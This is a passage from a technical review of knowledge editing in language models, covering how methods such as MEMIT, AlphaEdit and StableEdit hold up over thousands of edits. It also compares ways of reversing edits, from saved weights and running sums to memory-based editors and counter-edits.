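Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. They used singular value decomposition to split MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B into rank-one pieces, then tested the strongest pieces in three ways.

The researchers first rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest pieces, which together made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 63% of its original performance on a set of language tasks. They then added random changes of equal size to different groups of input directions. Changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest had almost no effect. Because the changes were the same size, the norm cannot explain the difference.

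In the final experiment, a model received 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Its performance was stable for about ten rounds and had collapsed by the twentieth. Over the same period, the strongest singular directions turned until they were almost at right angles to their original positions. A broader measure, which compared the whole set of strong directions before and after editing, fell sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been declining for several rounds. Damage to these directions therefore accompanies the collapse, but the broader measure would have given a late warning.

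Experiments that prevent the damage provide better evidence. Zhang and colleagues developed REVIVE, which expresses each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions and removes every part that involves a dominant input or output direction. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, MEMIT's efficacy was 0.08% without REVIVE and 83.5% with it. But REVIVE also kept the weights smaller. In the GPT-J test, the norm ended at 163 instead of 20,947, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from protecting the dominant directions and how much from limiting the size of the weights.

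### Misaligned edits in a large batch

Batch editing avoids the problems of making edits one after another, but it also gets harder as the number of facts grows. In the two-fact example, each fact received 18% of the change meant for the other. This does little harm if the two changes are similar, and more if they point in different directions.

*EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch embedding misalignment. For each fact, the paper calculates the similarity of its key to every other key in the batch, and of its requested change to every other requested change. The fact's misalignment score is the KL divergence between these two sets of similarities. The score is low if facts with similar keys also need similar changes.

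Each fact's error has a proven upper limit that rises with the fact's misalignment. The limit is loose, since even with no misalignment it allows an error about as large as the requested change, so the argument rests mainly on experiments. As the batch grew from 200 to 1,000 MEMIT edits in Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 86.8% and total misalignment rose from 79 to 554. Much of that rise comes from adding up more facts, as the average per fact rose from 0.40 to 0.55. In DeepSeek 7B, the average rose by slightly more, but accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%.

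Comparing facts within one batch is more convincing. Dai and colleagues put 50 tokens of other text before each prompt in a batch of 200. Llama 2 got 90% right for the ten best-aligned facts and 45% for the ten worst-aligned. DeepSeek got 91% and 47%.

The EAMET method adds a penalty to the search for each new value, so that the similarities among the requested changes match those among the keys. The table shows strict efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, with a short piece of other text before each prompt.

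| Model | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | EAMET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.0 | 0.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.0 | 3.0 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.1 | 22.5 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.1 | 83.2 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.8 | 59.0 | 93.9 |

EAMET greatly improved results on the models where MEMIT did badly but made almost no difference on the last two. MEMIT's total misalignment was higher on Qwen than on Llama 2 7B, even though its edits worked far better on Qwen. Misalignment therefore helps predict which facts in a batch will fail, but not which models can be edited in large batches.

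### AlphaEdit's protected directions

MEMIT weighs damage to old knowledge against the success of new edits. *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead rules out changes along the directions that old keys use. It builds a projection matrix P that removes those directions from any vector, so that P*k*₀ = 0 for every preserved key *k*₀. The remaining directions form the null space of the preserved knowledge. The update for a new fact is

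$$\Delta_t = r_t k_t^T P\,\big(\lambda I + K_{prev}K_{prev}^T P + k_t k_t^T P\big)^{-1}$$

Here K_prev holds the keys of all earlier edits, and λ discourages large updates. (This λ is separate from the one in MEMIT.)

Old outputs stay the same because Δ*k*₀ = 0 for any preserved key *k*₀, however large the requested change. Multiplying the bracket by *k*₀ removes every term that contains P and leaves λ*k*₀. The inverse therefore maps *k*₀ to *k*₀/λ, and the P in front of the bracket maps that to zero.

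Suppose ordinary keys use only the first of two directions, so that P keeps only the second. With λ = 1 and no earlier edits, an edit to the key (1, 1) gives Δ = *r*(0, 0.5). The edited fact receives half the change, and the key (1, 0) receives none. An edit to the key (2, 0) would have no effect, because that key lies entirely in the protected direction. Real keys use almost every direction to some extent, so P treats directions with very little activity as free, and the protection is only approximate.

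Earlier edits get weaker protection than preserved knowledge because the K_prev term penalizes changes to their outputs but does not prevent them. Without this term, each step would not account for previous edits at all, as in sequential MEMIT.

AlphaEdit usually withstands more sequential edits than MEMIT, but the margin varies widely. After 20,000 zsRE edits in rounds of 100, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 8B was 86.1%, compared with 0.1% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit scored 50.2% on GPT-J and zero on Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues saw Llama 3's general language ability collapse completely after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits. Liu and colleagues, who made one edit per step, saw AlphaEdit fail on the same family of models after about 2,000. AlphaEdit's poor scores in the single-batch table may have a related cause, since confining the update to fewer directions leaves less room for 10,000 facts.

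### Normalisation over long sequences

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the tests with 20,000 edits. They noticed a step, which they call lifelong normalisation, shared by the editing methods that last longest, such as UltraEdit and RLEdit.

These editors do not search for a target value as MEMIT does. For each fact, they record the key *h* that enters the edited matrix and the gradient *v*, which shows how the matrix's output affects the error on the new answer. They join *h* and *v* into one vector *z* and standardise each entry:

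$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

The mean *m* and standard deviation σ cover all the edits so far. After a round of *n* edits that brings the total to *N*, the mean moves towards the round's own average by a fraction *n*/*N* of the distance between them. UltraEdit then calculates the update as

$$\Delta = V H^T (H H^T + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where H holds the round's keys and V its standardised gradients, rescaled and with their signs reversed. This has the same form as the MEMIT formula, with λI in place of C₀.

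Subtracting the mean matters because the gradients for different facts can share a large common part. Suppose they alternate between (5, 1) and (5, −1). Without normalisation, the shared 5 would enter every update and keep pushing the weights in the same direction, although it has nothing to do with any particular fact. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The sum of 10,000 updates of equal length is 10,000 times as long as one update if they all point the same way, but only 100 times as long if they are at right angles to one another.

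Ma and colleagues assume that all edits come from the same distribution and that the average gradient changes more and more slowly. Under these assumptions, they prove that each update stays limited in size and that updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular on average. They could not check the second assumption directly, but their running estimates settled quickly. Small updates keep the gradients' distribution steady, and a steady distribution makes the running averages more accurate, which keeps the updates small.

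This would explain why Ma and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the second half of a sequence of edits worked less well alone than after the first half. Their editor, StableEdit, therefore begins with warm-up edits to get accurate averages. It replaces the separate standard deviations with a full covariance matrix, which also removes correlations between the gradient's entries.

StableEdit made 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit in rounds of 100. Efficacy rose from 39.1% to 74.5% on Mistral 7B, from 24.9% to 72.4% on Llama 3 8B and from 30.0% to 71.5% on GPT-J. Specificity, which is measured on unrelated questions, also rose, from 41.6% to 56.5% on Mistral. It would not have risen if the edits had left unrelated answers unchanged, so they must also have taught the model something general about this kind of question.

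In a test of 20,000 edits on Mistral, StableEdit's edits stopped having any effect when normalisation was removed. Efficacy fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which is the unedited model's score, and generalisation and specificity also returned almost exactly to their original levels. Ma and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but the test shows only that StableEdit needs normalisation to work, not that the editor would wreck the model without it.

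### Matching the batch solution step by step

Liu and colleagues asked whether a sequence could end with exactly the weights that one large batch would have produced. They found a rule that does this. Let Δ be the total change to the original weights so far, and let A be C₀ plus *kk*ᵀ for every edit, including the new one. Then

$$\Delta_{t} = \Delta_{t-1} + (r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T A_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + k_t k_t^T$$

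The requested change *r* always comes from the original model. The rule subtracts Δ*k*, which is what the new fact already receives from earlier edits, so that the editor supplies only the rest. The matrix A holds all the information about earlier keys that the formula needs, and it stays the same size however many edits there are.

The two-fact example shows what each part of the rule contributes:

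| How the second edit treats the first | Fact at (2, 0) receives | Fact at (1, 1) receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% of *r*, 67% of *s* | 40% of *r*, 67% of *s* |
| Includes its key in the inverse | 80% of *r*, 18% of *s* | 40% of *r*, 55% of *s* |
| Also subtracts what (1, 1) already receives | 73% of *r*, 18% of *s* | 18% of *r*, 55% of *s* |
| One batch, for comparison | 73% of *r*, 18% of *s* | 18% of *r*, 55% of *s* |

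After 6,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT with this rule had a strict efficacy of 96.4%. The best of six other methods had 64.6%, and the remaining five had zero. Liu and colleagues also derived a version of the rule for AlphaEdit, which reached 92.5% on Llama 3 and 95.6% on GPT-J after 10,000 edits.

The rule cannot do better than the batch it copies. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits on Qwen3-8B, MEMIT's efficacy with the rule fell gradually from 98.8% to 91.3%, and the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell gradually from 72.5% to 70.5%.

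Rounding errors also build up if the editor calculates each step from the previous one. The fastest version of the rule updates both the inverse of A and the weights this way. It made 10,000 edits in 9 hours, while ordinary sequential MEMIT took 16, but its efficacy on Qwen3-8B was 81.2%. Recalculating the inverse at each step raised this to 88.2%. The result matched the batch's 91.3% only when Liu and colleagues recalculated the entire change from the original weights each time.

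Sequential edits match a single batch exactly only if the editor also treats each layer separately. MEMIT usually edits layer by layer, so each change alters the next layer's keys. With that procedure, applying the rule sequentially scored 89.7%, while a single batch scored 92.1%. Searching for each new value on the current model raised the sequential score to 93.8%, which is higher than the batch score, but the two methods were then no longer equivalent.

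### The largest tests so far

Edit counts are hard to compare, because 10,000 edits in rounds of 100 change the weights only 100 times. This may explain why studies seem to disagree about filters like REVIVE, which trim each update after another method has calculated it. Zhang and colleagues found large benefits over 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues, who made one edit per step, tested four other filters on a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits and found that the filters delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

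| Work | Method | Most edits | Edits per update | Updates | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | MEMIT | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 6 billion parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | Batch-equivalent rule | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 8 billion |
| Dai and colleagues | EAMET | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1 | 8 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | REVIVE | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 8 billion |
| Ma and colleagues | StableEdit | 2,000,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 8 billion |

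EAMET also made 10,000 edits in a single batch to a model with 13 billion parameters, and in 2022 MEMIT did the same to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. None of the sequential tests used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how many successive edits much larger models would withstand.

### Later edits depend on earlier ones

The methods that keep working over long sequences of edits do so by making each update depend on earlier ones. AlphaEdit includes the keys from earlier edits in the matrix it inverts, StableEdit uses averages over all previous edits, and the batch-equivalent rule subtracts what earlier edits already contribute. Even plain sequential MEMIT usually searches for each new value on a model that contains the earlier edits.

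This makes a single early edit harder to undo. Subtracting its update matrix does not produce the model that would have existed without the edit, because later updates still contain adjustments for it. In the two-fact example, the batch-equivalent rule corrects the second request by −0.4*r* to allow for the first edit, and that correction remains if someone then subtracts the first update.

Undoing the whole sequence is much simpler for anyone who still has the original weights. The batch-equivalent rule requires a copy of those weights for its calculations. MEMIT and AlphaEdit can run without a copy, so their users will have one only if they saved it before the first edit.

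## What counts as reversing an edit, and when reversal is exact

Suppose a company has edited 10,000 facts into a model and later regrets some of them. It might want to restore the old weights, the old behaviour, or one old answer, or to get the model it would have had without one particular edit. How hard each is depends mostly on what the company saved.

| Goal | What has to match | What one needs |
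|---|---|---|
| Restore the weights | Every number in the edited matrices | A copy of the original matrices, or all the update matrices |
| Restore all behaviour | The output for every possible input | For an exact result, usually the same as above |
| Restore one answer | The original object, on the edit prompt and its rewordings | The edited model and the old answer |
| Remove one edit among many | The model that would exist if nobody had made that edit | The original weights and the list of other edits |

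Someone who has only the edited model must estimate what changed, even to remove just a few chosen edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) attempts this kind of selective removal.

Restoring the original weights also restores the behaviour, because the same weights produce the same outputs. But a model can return to its original behaviour with different weights. For example, adding a matrix that acts only on a direction in which no key has a component would change the weights without changing any answers.

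Caddeo and colleagues therefore define reversibility by behaviour. They compare the reverted model with the original on the edited fact, its paraphrases, neighbouring facts and perplexity, and treat reversal as a matter of degree. This is practical to test, but two models can score the same while giving different answers. If the original model gets 80 of 100 neighbouring facts right and the reverted model gets a different 80 right, up to 40 answers have changed. A stricter test would compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt.

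Restoring one answer requires much less than restoring the old weights. A counter-edit can attempt it without those weights if the editor knows the model's previous answer, but a saved list of MEMIT requests does not include that answer.

### When someone saved the weights or the updates

Anyone with a copy of the original matrices can reverse the edits by restoring those matrices. This works regardless of the number or order of the edits, even if the model had collapsed. For Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues put the size of this copy at about 0.2 GB per edited layer, or 1 GB for five layers, compared with 32 GB to load the model. Researchers rarely need to save a copy, because they mostly edit public models that they can download again. A company that edits its own private model has a backup only if it makes one.

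Subtracting the sum of all the update matrices also restores the original weights, apart from rounding error. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 0.0456 to a weight of 9.97 would give 10.0, and subtracting 0.0456 again would give 9.95. Standard 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, so the error is usually tiny, but it grows when the updates are much larger than the original weights. After 10,000 sequential MEMIT edits, the norm of one GPT-J matrix was about 200 times its original value, and subtracting updates that large would lose roughly two digits of accuracy.

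One fact's contribution to a layer fits in two vectors, so the updates for a few facts take up less space than the matrix they change. Beyond about 3,300 facts in GPT-J, saving the original matrix takes less space.

### Removing one fact from a batch

*Baseline* (2025), a paper on version control for data, gives a useful standard for undoing one change among many. The result should be the same as if that change had never been made but all the later ones had. Deleting the change from the record may not achieve this, because later changes can depend on it.

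At first sight, the MEMIT formula makes removal easy, because the update is a sum with one term for each fact:

$$\Delta = \sum_i r_i k_i^T A^{-1}, \qquad A = C_0 + \sum_j k_j k_j^T$$

An editor could save each term and subtract it on request. But A contains every key in the batch, so the remaining terms still make allowance for the fact that has gone. The two-fact example, with changes *r* and *s* requested for the keys (2, 0) and (1, 1), shows the difference:

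| State of the model | Key (2, 0) receives | Key (1, 1) receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts edited in one batch | 73% of *r*, 18% of *s* | 18% of *r*, 55% of *s* |
| First fact's term subtracted | 18% of *s* | 55% of *s* |
| Batch solved without the first fact | 67% of *s* | 67% of *s* |

Subtraction removes all of *r*, but the second edit stays weaker than it would have been because its term still protects the first fact's key. The second edit therefore also spills over less onto (2, 0), which the editor might welcome, but the result is not the model that would have existed without the first edit.

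*MetaKE* (2026) expresses the shares in the first row as a matrix of interactions between requests. Subtracting a fact's term is exact only if that fact interacts with no other fact in the batch. When C₀ is the identity matrix, this means that the fact's key is at right angles to all the other keys.

Better records allow exact removal even when the keys overlap. One way for Liu and colleagues to reproduce the batch solution is to keep two running sums for each layer, A and

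$$B = \sum_i r_i k_i^T$$

and calculate the edited matrix as W₀ + BA⁻¹. They use the sums to add facts, but the same arithmetic can take one out. The editor subtracts the fact's *kk*ᵀ from A and its *rk*ᵀ from B, then recalculates the matrix. In the example, this gives *s*(0.33, 0.33), which is exactly the solution without the first fact. For Llama 3 8B, the original matrix and the two sums take up a little over 1 GB per layer, however many facts there are. The editor also needs the key and requested change of the fact to be removed.

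Removing one fact from the batch this way is exact only if the editor treats the layers independently and takes all keys and requested changes from the original model. MEMIT usually edits layer by layer, so removing a fact from layer 3 changes the keys in layer 4. To remove the fact exactly, one must restore the original weights and run the batch again without it.

Rerunning a batch can take less time than the first run, which is mostly spent finding the target hidden states. MEMIT finds each target separately on the original model, so an editor who saved the targets for 10,000 edits to GPT-J would have to repeat only the last 0.9 hours of work.

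### Removing one edit from a sequence

To see what subtraction leaves behind in a sequence, take the same two facts, with C₀ as the identity matrix for both edits. The first edit gives

$$\Delta_1 = r\,(0.4,\ 0)$$

This also changes the value for the second key, (1, 1), by 0.4*r*. Now suppose the second edit aims for a value that differs from the original one by *s*. The model already supplies 0.4*r*, so the editor requests only the difference:

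$$\Delta_2 = (s - 0.4r)\,(0.33,\ 0.33)$$

(The earlier sequential example used *s* itself as the request, to show the effect of the inverse alone.) If someone then subtracts Δ₁, the second key is left with

$$0.67\,(s - 0.4r) \approx 0.67s - 0.27r$$

The second edit alone would have given the second key 0.67*s*. The remaining −0.27*r* is a correction for the first edit, which has been removed. Before the subtraction, the second key received 0.67*s* + 0.13*r*, so removing the first edit doubled the unwanted part and reversed its direction. The first key, (2, 0), also ends up with 0.67*s* − 0.27*r*, so the same error affects the fact the subtraction was meant to restore.

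Subtraction is exact if the first update has no effect on the second key:

$$\Delta_1 k_2 = 0$$

The request in the second edit is then *s*, the same as it would be without the first edit. The condition also covers versions of MEMIT that include earlier keys in the inverse, because a first key that satisfies it does not change the second update. In a longer sequence of edits, the removed update must have no effect on any later key. In a real model, the search for the second target must also give the same result, which is harder to guarantee because the search runs through the whole edited network.

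Keys of different subjects overlap much less than these two. For a second key of (0.08, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the first, the leftover would be about 0.03*r*. Subtracting one edit from a short sequence may therefore do little harm, but subtracting thousands could leave many small errors that add up.

*O-Edit* (2024) saved every update from a sequence of MEMIT edits, then, for each edit, applied the sum of all the other updates to that edit's key. Ideally the result would be zero, but it was substantial, and the paper attributes MEMIT's failures in sequential editing to this. The test combined earlier and later updates, so it does not show how much damage removing any one of them would do.

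An editor can always subtract the most recent edit exactly, apart from rounding, because no later update depends on it. To remove an older edit, the editor can subtract the updates from the newest back to the unwanted one, then redo the later edits. This takes little compute for a recent mistake, but removing the first of 10,000 edits means redoing the other 9,999.

### A system built on saved updates

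*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that saves the weight difference from every edit and keeps a database of the current facts. If a country's president has already been edited and a user requests a new one, the system subtracts the saved update for the old fact before making the new edit. If the former president returns to office, the system can add the saved update back instead of calculating a new one.

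Zhang and colleagues say that this eliminates the previous edit "perfectly". That is true of the last edit, but it is true of an older edit only if later updates did not depend on it. In their tests, two or three users edited the same fact in turn. The table shows the results for three users as percentages.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.7 | 32.8 |
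| GPT-J | OneEdit with MEMIT | 83.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | OneEdit with MEMIT | 85.2 | 99.4 |

Rolling back the old edit appears to have prevented serious damage in GPT-J, but Qwen2 was barely damaged even without the rollback. OneEdit's lower efficacy may come from other parts of the system, such as the small model that turns users' sentences into fact triples. None of these scores comes from comparing the rolled-back model with one that never received the old edit, so they don't measure how completely the edit was removed.

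Zhang and colleagues also say that storing the updates takes negligible space. That is true for a few edits, but full 32-bit difference matrices for the six layers that MEMIT changes in GPT-J take up 1.6 GB per edit, or 16 TB for 10,000 edits. Storing each single-fact update as two vectors per layer would reduce the total to about 5 GB.

### Edits that stay outside the original weights

Some editors make removal easier by leaving the original weights alone. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which stores edits as text in a list. For each input, a classifier estimates whether any stored edit applies. If one does, a separate model answers using the most relevant edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. Since SERAC only appends edits to the list, making them one by one gives the same system as making them all at once. Deleting an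 entry therefore leaves exactly the system that would have existed without it.

GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), stores edits in a table attached to one layer of the model. Each entry has a replacement output, a radius and a key, which is the hidden state for an edited input. If a new input's hidden state falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored one. Otherwise the layer works as before.

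Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that users can easily undo GRACE's edits by changing its table. Deleting the whole table restores the original model exactly, but removing a single edit is less exact because one entry can serve several edits that share an answer. In a test with 1,000 zsRE edits, GRACE used only 137 keys, or about seven edits per key, so deleting a key can undo edits that someone wanted to keep.

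Adding an entry can also shrink the radius of an old one. Suppose a key has a radius of 3, and an edit with a different answer arrives at a distance of 2. GRACE sets both radii to 1 so that they don't overlap. If someone later deletes the new entry, the old radius stays at 1, and rewordings between 1 and 3 away no longer receive the old edit. An exact removal would also have to restore the old radius.

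In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by training a separate small LoRA module for each edit and never changing it afterwards. Their method, SoLA, stores each module with a routing key, the hidden state of the input's last token. When a question arrives, the first edited layer finds the nearest key. If the distance is below 0.01, SoLA switches on that key's module in all the edited layers. To undo an edit, the user deletes its key, so its module no longer runs.

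Luo and colleagues demonstrated this by editing a model's answers to five zsRE questions, then deleting four of the keys. The model returned to its original wrong answers on those four questions and kept the edited answer on the fifth. For example, it placed the star Nu Cancri in Hydra before the edit, in Cancer after it, and in Hydra again once they deleted the key.

The demonstration used five questions, too few to measure how reliable the rollback is, and did not include rewordings or unrelated prompts. The design is stronger evidence that the rollback works, because once the key is deleted, the original weights process the question unless another key matches it. That other key would also have matched if the deleted edit had never existed. Users could already delete edits from SERAC and GRACE in 2022, although Luo and colleagues describe SoLA as the first reversible editor.

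### The costs of keeping edits separate

Storage grows with the number of edits. SERAC needs about 3 KB per edit, but its classifier and second model can be large compared with the original. In a fact-checking test, they raised memory use from 0.44 to 1.18 GB. SoLA's modules need more space per edit. A module of rank 4, the size Luo and colleagues chose, would need 81,920 numbers for a matrix the size of GPT-J's W_out, so 10,000 modules would need about 12 times as much space as the matrix. Looking up edits also takes time. GRACE made a small question-answering model 1.32 times slower on average, although the delay did not grow as the table filled.

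Routing errors are a more serious drawback, because an edit works only if the system detects when to use it. On a difficult question-answering test, SERAC's classifier detected 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of harder cases, such as questions whose answers followed from the edit. On fact-checking, it wrongly applied edits to 29.4% of the hardest unrelated claims.

GRACE has similar trouble with inputs that differ from the stored ones. *PRISM Edit* (2026) reports a clear drop on paraphrases for GRACE and for WISE, an editor that routes questions to a second copy of part of the model. In the OneEdit experiments with one user, GRACE scored perfectly on efficacy and specificity but zero on reversed facts, one-step inferences and other names for the subject. Such edits are easy to remove partly because they affect little else.

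Routing can also get worse over time. Luo and colleagues studied MELO, an earlier editor that groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. The more often the centres moved, the more often MELO chose the wrong module. SoLA's fixed keys prevent this drift, but SoLA could still miss an unusual rewording because its distance limit is strict.

These edits can be deleted only while they are stored separately from the model's weights. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if SERAC's list of edits grows too long, one could train a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system and then empty the list. This would write the edits into the copy's weights, where deleting a list entry can no longer remove them. Adding a LoRA module to the original matrix likewise turns the module into an ordinary weight update, which can be undone only with a saved copy of the module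 or of the original matrix.

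## Undoing an edit with a second edit

Someone who saved neither the original weights nor the updates can still try a counter-edit, which runs the editing method again with the old answer as the new target. If an edit changed Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the counter-edit would use basketball as the target. This usually brings the old answer back, but the second update rarely cancels the first.

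### What the least-squares formula leaves behind

Take the earlier example of a single idealised layer, with C₀ as the identity matrix and a requested change *r* for the key (2, 0). MEMIT's update was *r*(0.4, 0), which gave the edited fact 80% of *r*. Now suppose that a counter-edit aims at exactly the old value. The current value differs from it by 0.8*r*, so the request is −0.8*r*, and the formula again delivers only 80% of what it is asked for:

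$$\Delta_2 = -0.8r\,(0.4,\ 0) = -r\,(0.32,\ 0)$$

The two updates add up to *r*(0.08, 0). That leaves 16% of *r* at the edited key and 8% at the key (1, 1), which neither edit was meant to change.

If the formula delivers a fraction α of each requested change, an edit and its counter-edit leave α(1 − α) of *r* at the edited key, which is at most a quarter. Repeating the counter-edit or spreading the change over several layers shrinks this remainder further. In the earlier six-layer example, MEMIT closed about 95% of the gap, so a counter-edit would leave about 5%.

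Methods that protect earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit and the batch-equivalent rule, make the problem worse, because the key (2, 0) counts twice in the matrix they invert. The counter-edit then moves the value back by only 0.36*r*. In effect, the formula fits the edit and the counter-edit as two facts that share a key, which produces a value between the two.

| Counter-edit | Left at (2, 0) | Left at (1, 1) |
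|---|---|---|
| None | 80% of *r* | 40% of *r* |
| MEMIT, aimed at the old value | 16% | 8% |
| The same counter-edit made twice | 3% | 2% |
| MEMIT with the edited key protected | 44% | 22% |

ROME always makes the edited layer map the key exactly to the requested value. If a second edit used the same key and the original value, its update would exactly cancel the first and restore the original weights.

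### An old word is not an old value

Someone who has only the edited model does not know the old value, so in practice neither method targets it. Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT to search for a hidden state that makes a chosen word likely, and many different states can do that.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first decides between basketball (positive) and baseball (negative), and the second holds something else about Jordan. The original state is (3, 1), and the first edit moves it to (−3, 2). A second edit only has to make the first number positive again, so it might produce (5, 2). The model then answers "basketball" more confidently than it originally did, and the second number is still 2 instead of 1.

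Let *e* be the difference between the value the search finds and the original value. A ROME counter-edit leaves a difference of *e* at the edited key, and a MEMIT counter-edit in the idealised layer leaves 0.16*r* + 0.8*e*.

To limit side effects, Meng and colleagues added a penalty to ROME's search that compares the result with the model being edited. In a counter-edit, that model already contains the first edit, so the penalty tends to preserve whatever shift the first edit caused.

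MEMIT edits are also hard to reverse because changes to layer 3 alter the keys that reach layers 4 to 8, so the counter-edit works with slightly different keys. Suppose the key was (2, 0) for the edit and is (2, 0.2) for the counter-edit. Even if both updates produced the full requested change and the second aimed at the old value, their sum would be about *r*(0.005, −0.05). A fact with key (0, 1), which the first edit did not affect, would then be off by 5% of *r*.

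### An experiment with counter-edits

Caddeo and colleagues tested how much these leftovers matter in real models, using CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and published the results in July 2026. With ROME, they edited one fact in the original model, swapped the old and new objects in the request, and edited again. They did this for 1,000 records, reloading the original model before each one. They never restored saved weights within a run.

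The paper's MEMIT experiment edited and reversed several facts at a time. The paper does not give the batch size, but the significance test for GPT-J matches 30 failures in 10,000 counter-edits (0.3%), and the spread of the scores suggests about ten facts per batch. If both estimates are right, the experiment reversed about 1,000 small batches and no large ones.

They also fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J in both directions. Memory errors reduced that test to 859 records.

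The table gives all scores as percentages. For the edit prompt and the paraphrases, the score is how often the model preferred the target of the latest edit, which is the edited object after the edit and the original object after the counter-edit. For the neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects, the score is how often the model preferred the original object, which is the true answer for those subjects.

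| Method and model | Stage | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | Edit | 100 | 97.7 | 75.6 |
| | Counter-edit | 99.9 | 96.1 | 78.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | Edit | 100 | 99.8 | 79.0 |
| | Counter-edit | 99.9 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | Edit | 94.5 | 80.9 | 77.0 |
| | Counter-edit | 98.9 | 96.2 | 78.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | Edit | 100 | 95.5 | 81.3 |
| | Counter-edit | 99.7 | 98.3 | 83.5 |
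| Fine-tuning, GPT-J | Edit | 100 | 97.0 | 10.2 |
| | Counter-edit | 100 | 99.5 | 99.3 |

Counter-edits work very well if the only aim is to get the old answer back. With MEMIT, they generalised to paraphrases better than the original edits did, especially in GPT-2 XL. This is probably because the counter-edits restored true facts, which the unedited parts of the network still support. Also, some edits in GPT-2 XL had failed, so there was nothing to reverse.

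### Perplexity and collapse

Caddeo and colleagues also measured perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences and divided it by the original model's perplexity, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

| Method and model | Median after edit | Median after counter-edit | Worst after edit | Worst after counter-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1.0001 | 1.0001 | 80,459 | 3,834 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1.0001 | 1.0004 | 1,204 | 1,229,461 |
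| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 1.0001 | 1.0002 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 1.0003 | 1.0003 | 1.002 | 1.005 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-J | 1.021 | 1.079 | 1.68 | 2.53 |

MEMIT hardly affected perplexity, even in the worst case. If the second edit undid the first, the perplexity ratio would move back towards 1, but in four of the five tests the median moved slightly further away (for MEMIT on GPT-J, from 1.00027 to 1.00032). By this measure, the second edit adds its own disturbance instead of removing the first one.

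ROME made the model collapse in 0.4% of cases, and the same four records caused the collapses in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Counter-edits did not restore the model in any of the four cases. They lowered average perplexity for the records about Chicago and Moscow, but only from above a million to 75,000 for Chicago and 418,000 for Moscow. They raised it from about 28,000 to 18 million for a place called Arthur, and from 19,000 to 124,000 for one called Bay.

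Caddeo and colleagues suggest that these edits fail because they concern places, which have many links to other facts. A simpler explanation is the known fault in ROME's original code. All four subjects are single words at the start of the prompt, which is where that fault occurs. If this is the cause, we can learn little from the collapses about counter-edits in general, except that a second edit does not reliably repair a broken model.

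### Is the original behaviour back?

According to the paper's abstract, parametric editing "can be both stable and reversible", but according to its discussion, rollback "does not act as a complete behavioral inverse". These statements are compatible if the first is about recovering the old answer and the second is about recovering the rest of the model's behavior.

However, the published scores are not enough to settle the second point. Caddeo and colleagues define reversal as a return to the original model's behaviour, but their significance tests compare the model after the counter-edit with the model after the first edit. They also evaluated the unedited model, but they report only the change in perplexity relative to it and omit its scores on the facts.

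Meng and colleagues published such scores for GPT-J in 2022, using a different sample of CounterFact. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the original object.

| State of GPT-J | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.8 | 82.3 | 83.5 |
| After ROME counter-edit | 99.9 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
| After MEMIT counter-edit | 99.7 | 98.3 | 83.5 |
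| After fine-tuning back | 100 | 99.5 | 99.3 |

After the counter-edits, GPT-J ranked the true object above the false one on the edit prompts about 15 percentage points more often than it had before any editing. This difference is too large to attribute to the sample. The unedited model ranked the false object higher for about one record in seven, while the counter-edited model almost never did. For those records, a successful counter-edit taught the model a new fact instead of reversing the edit.

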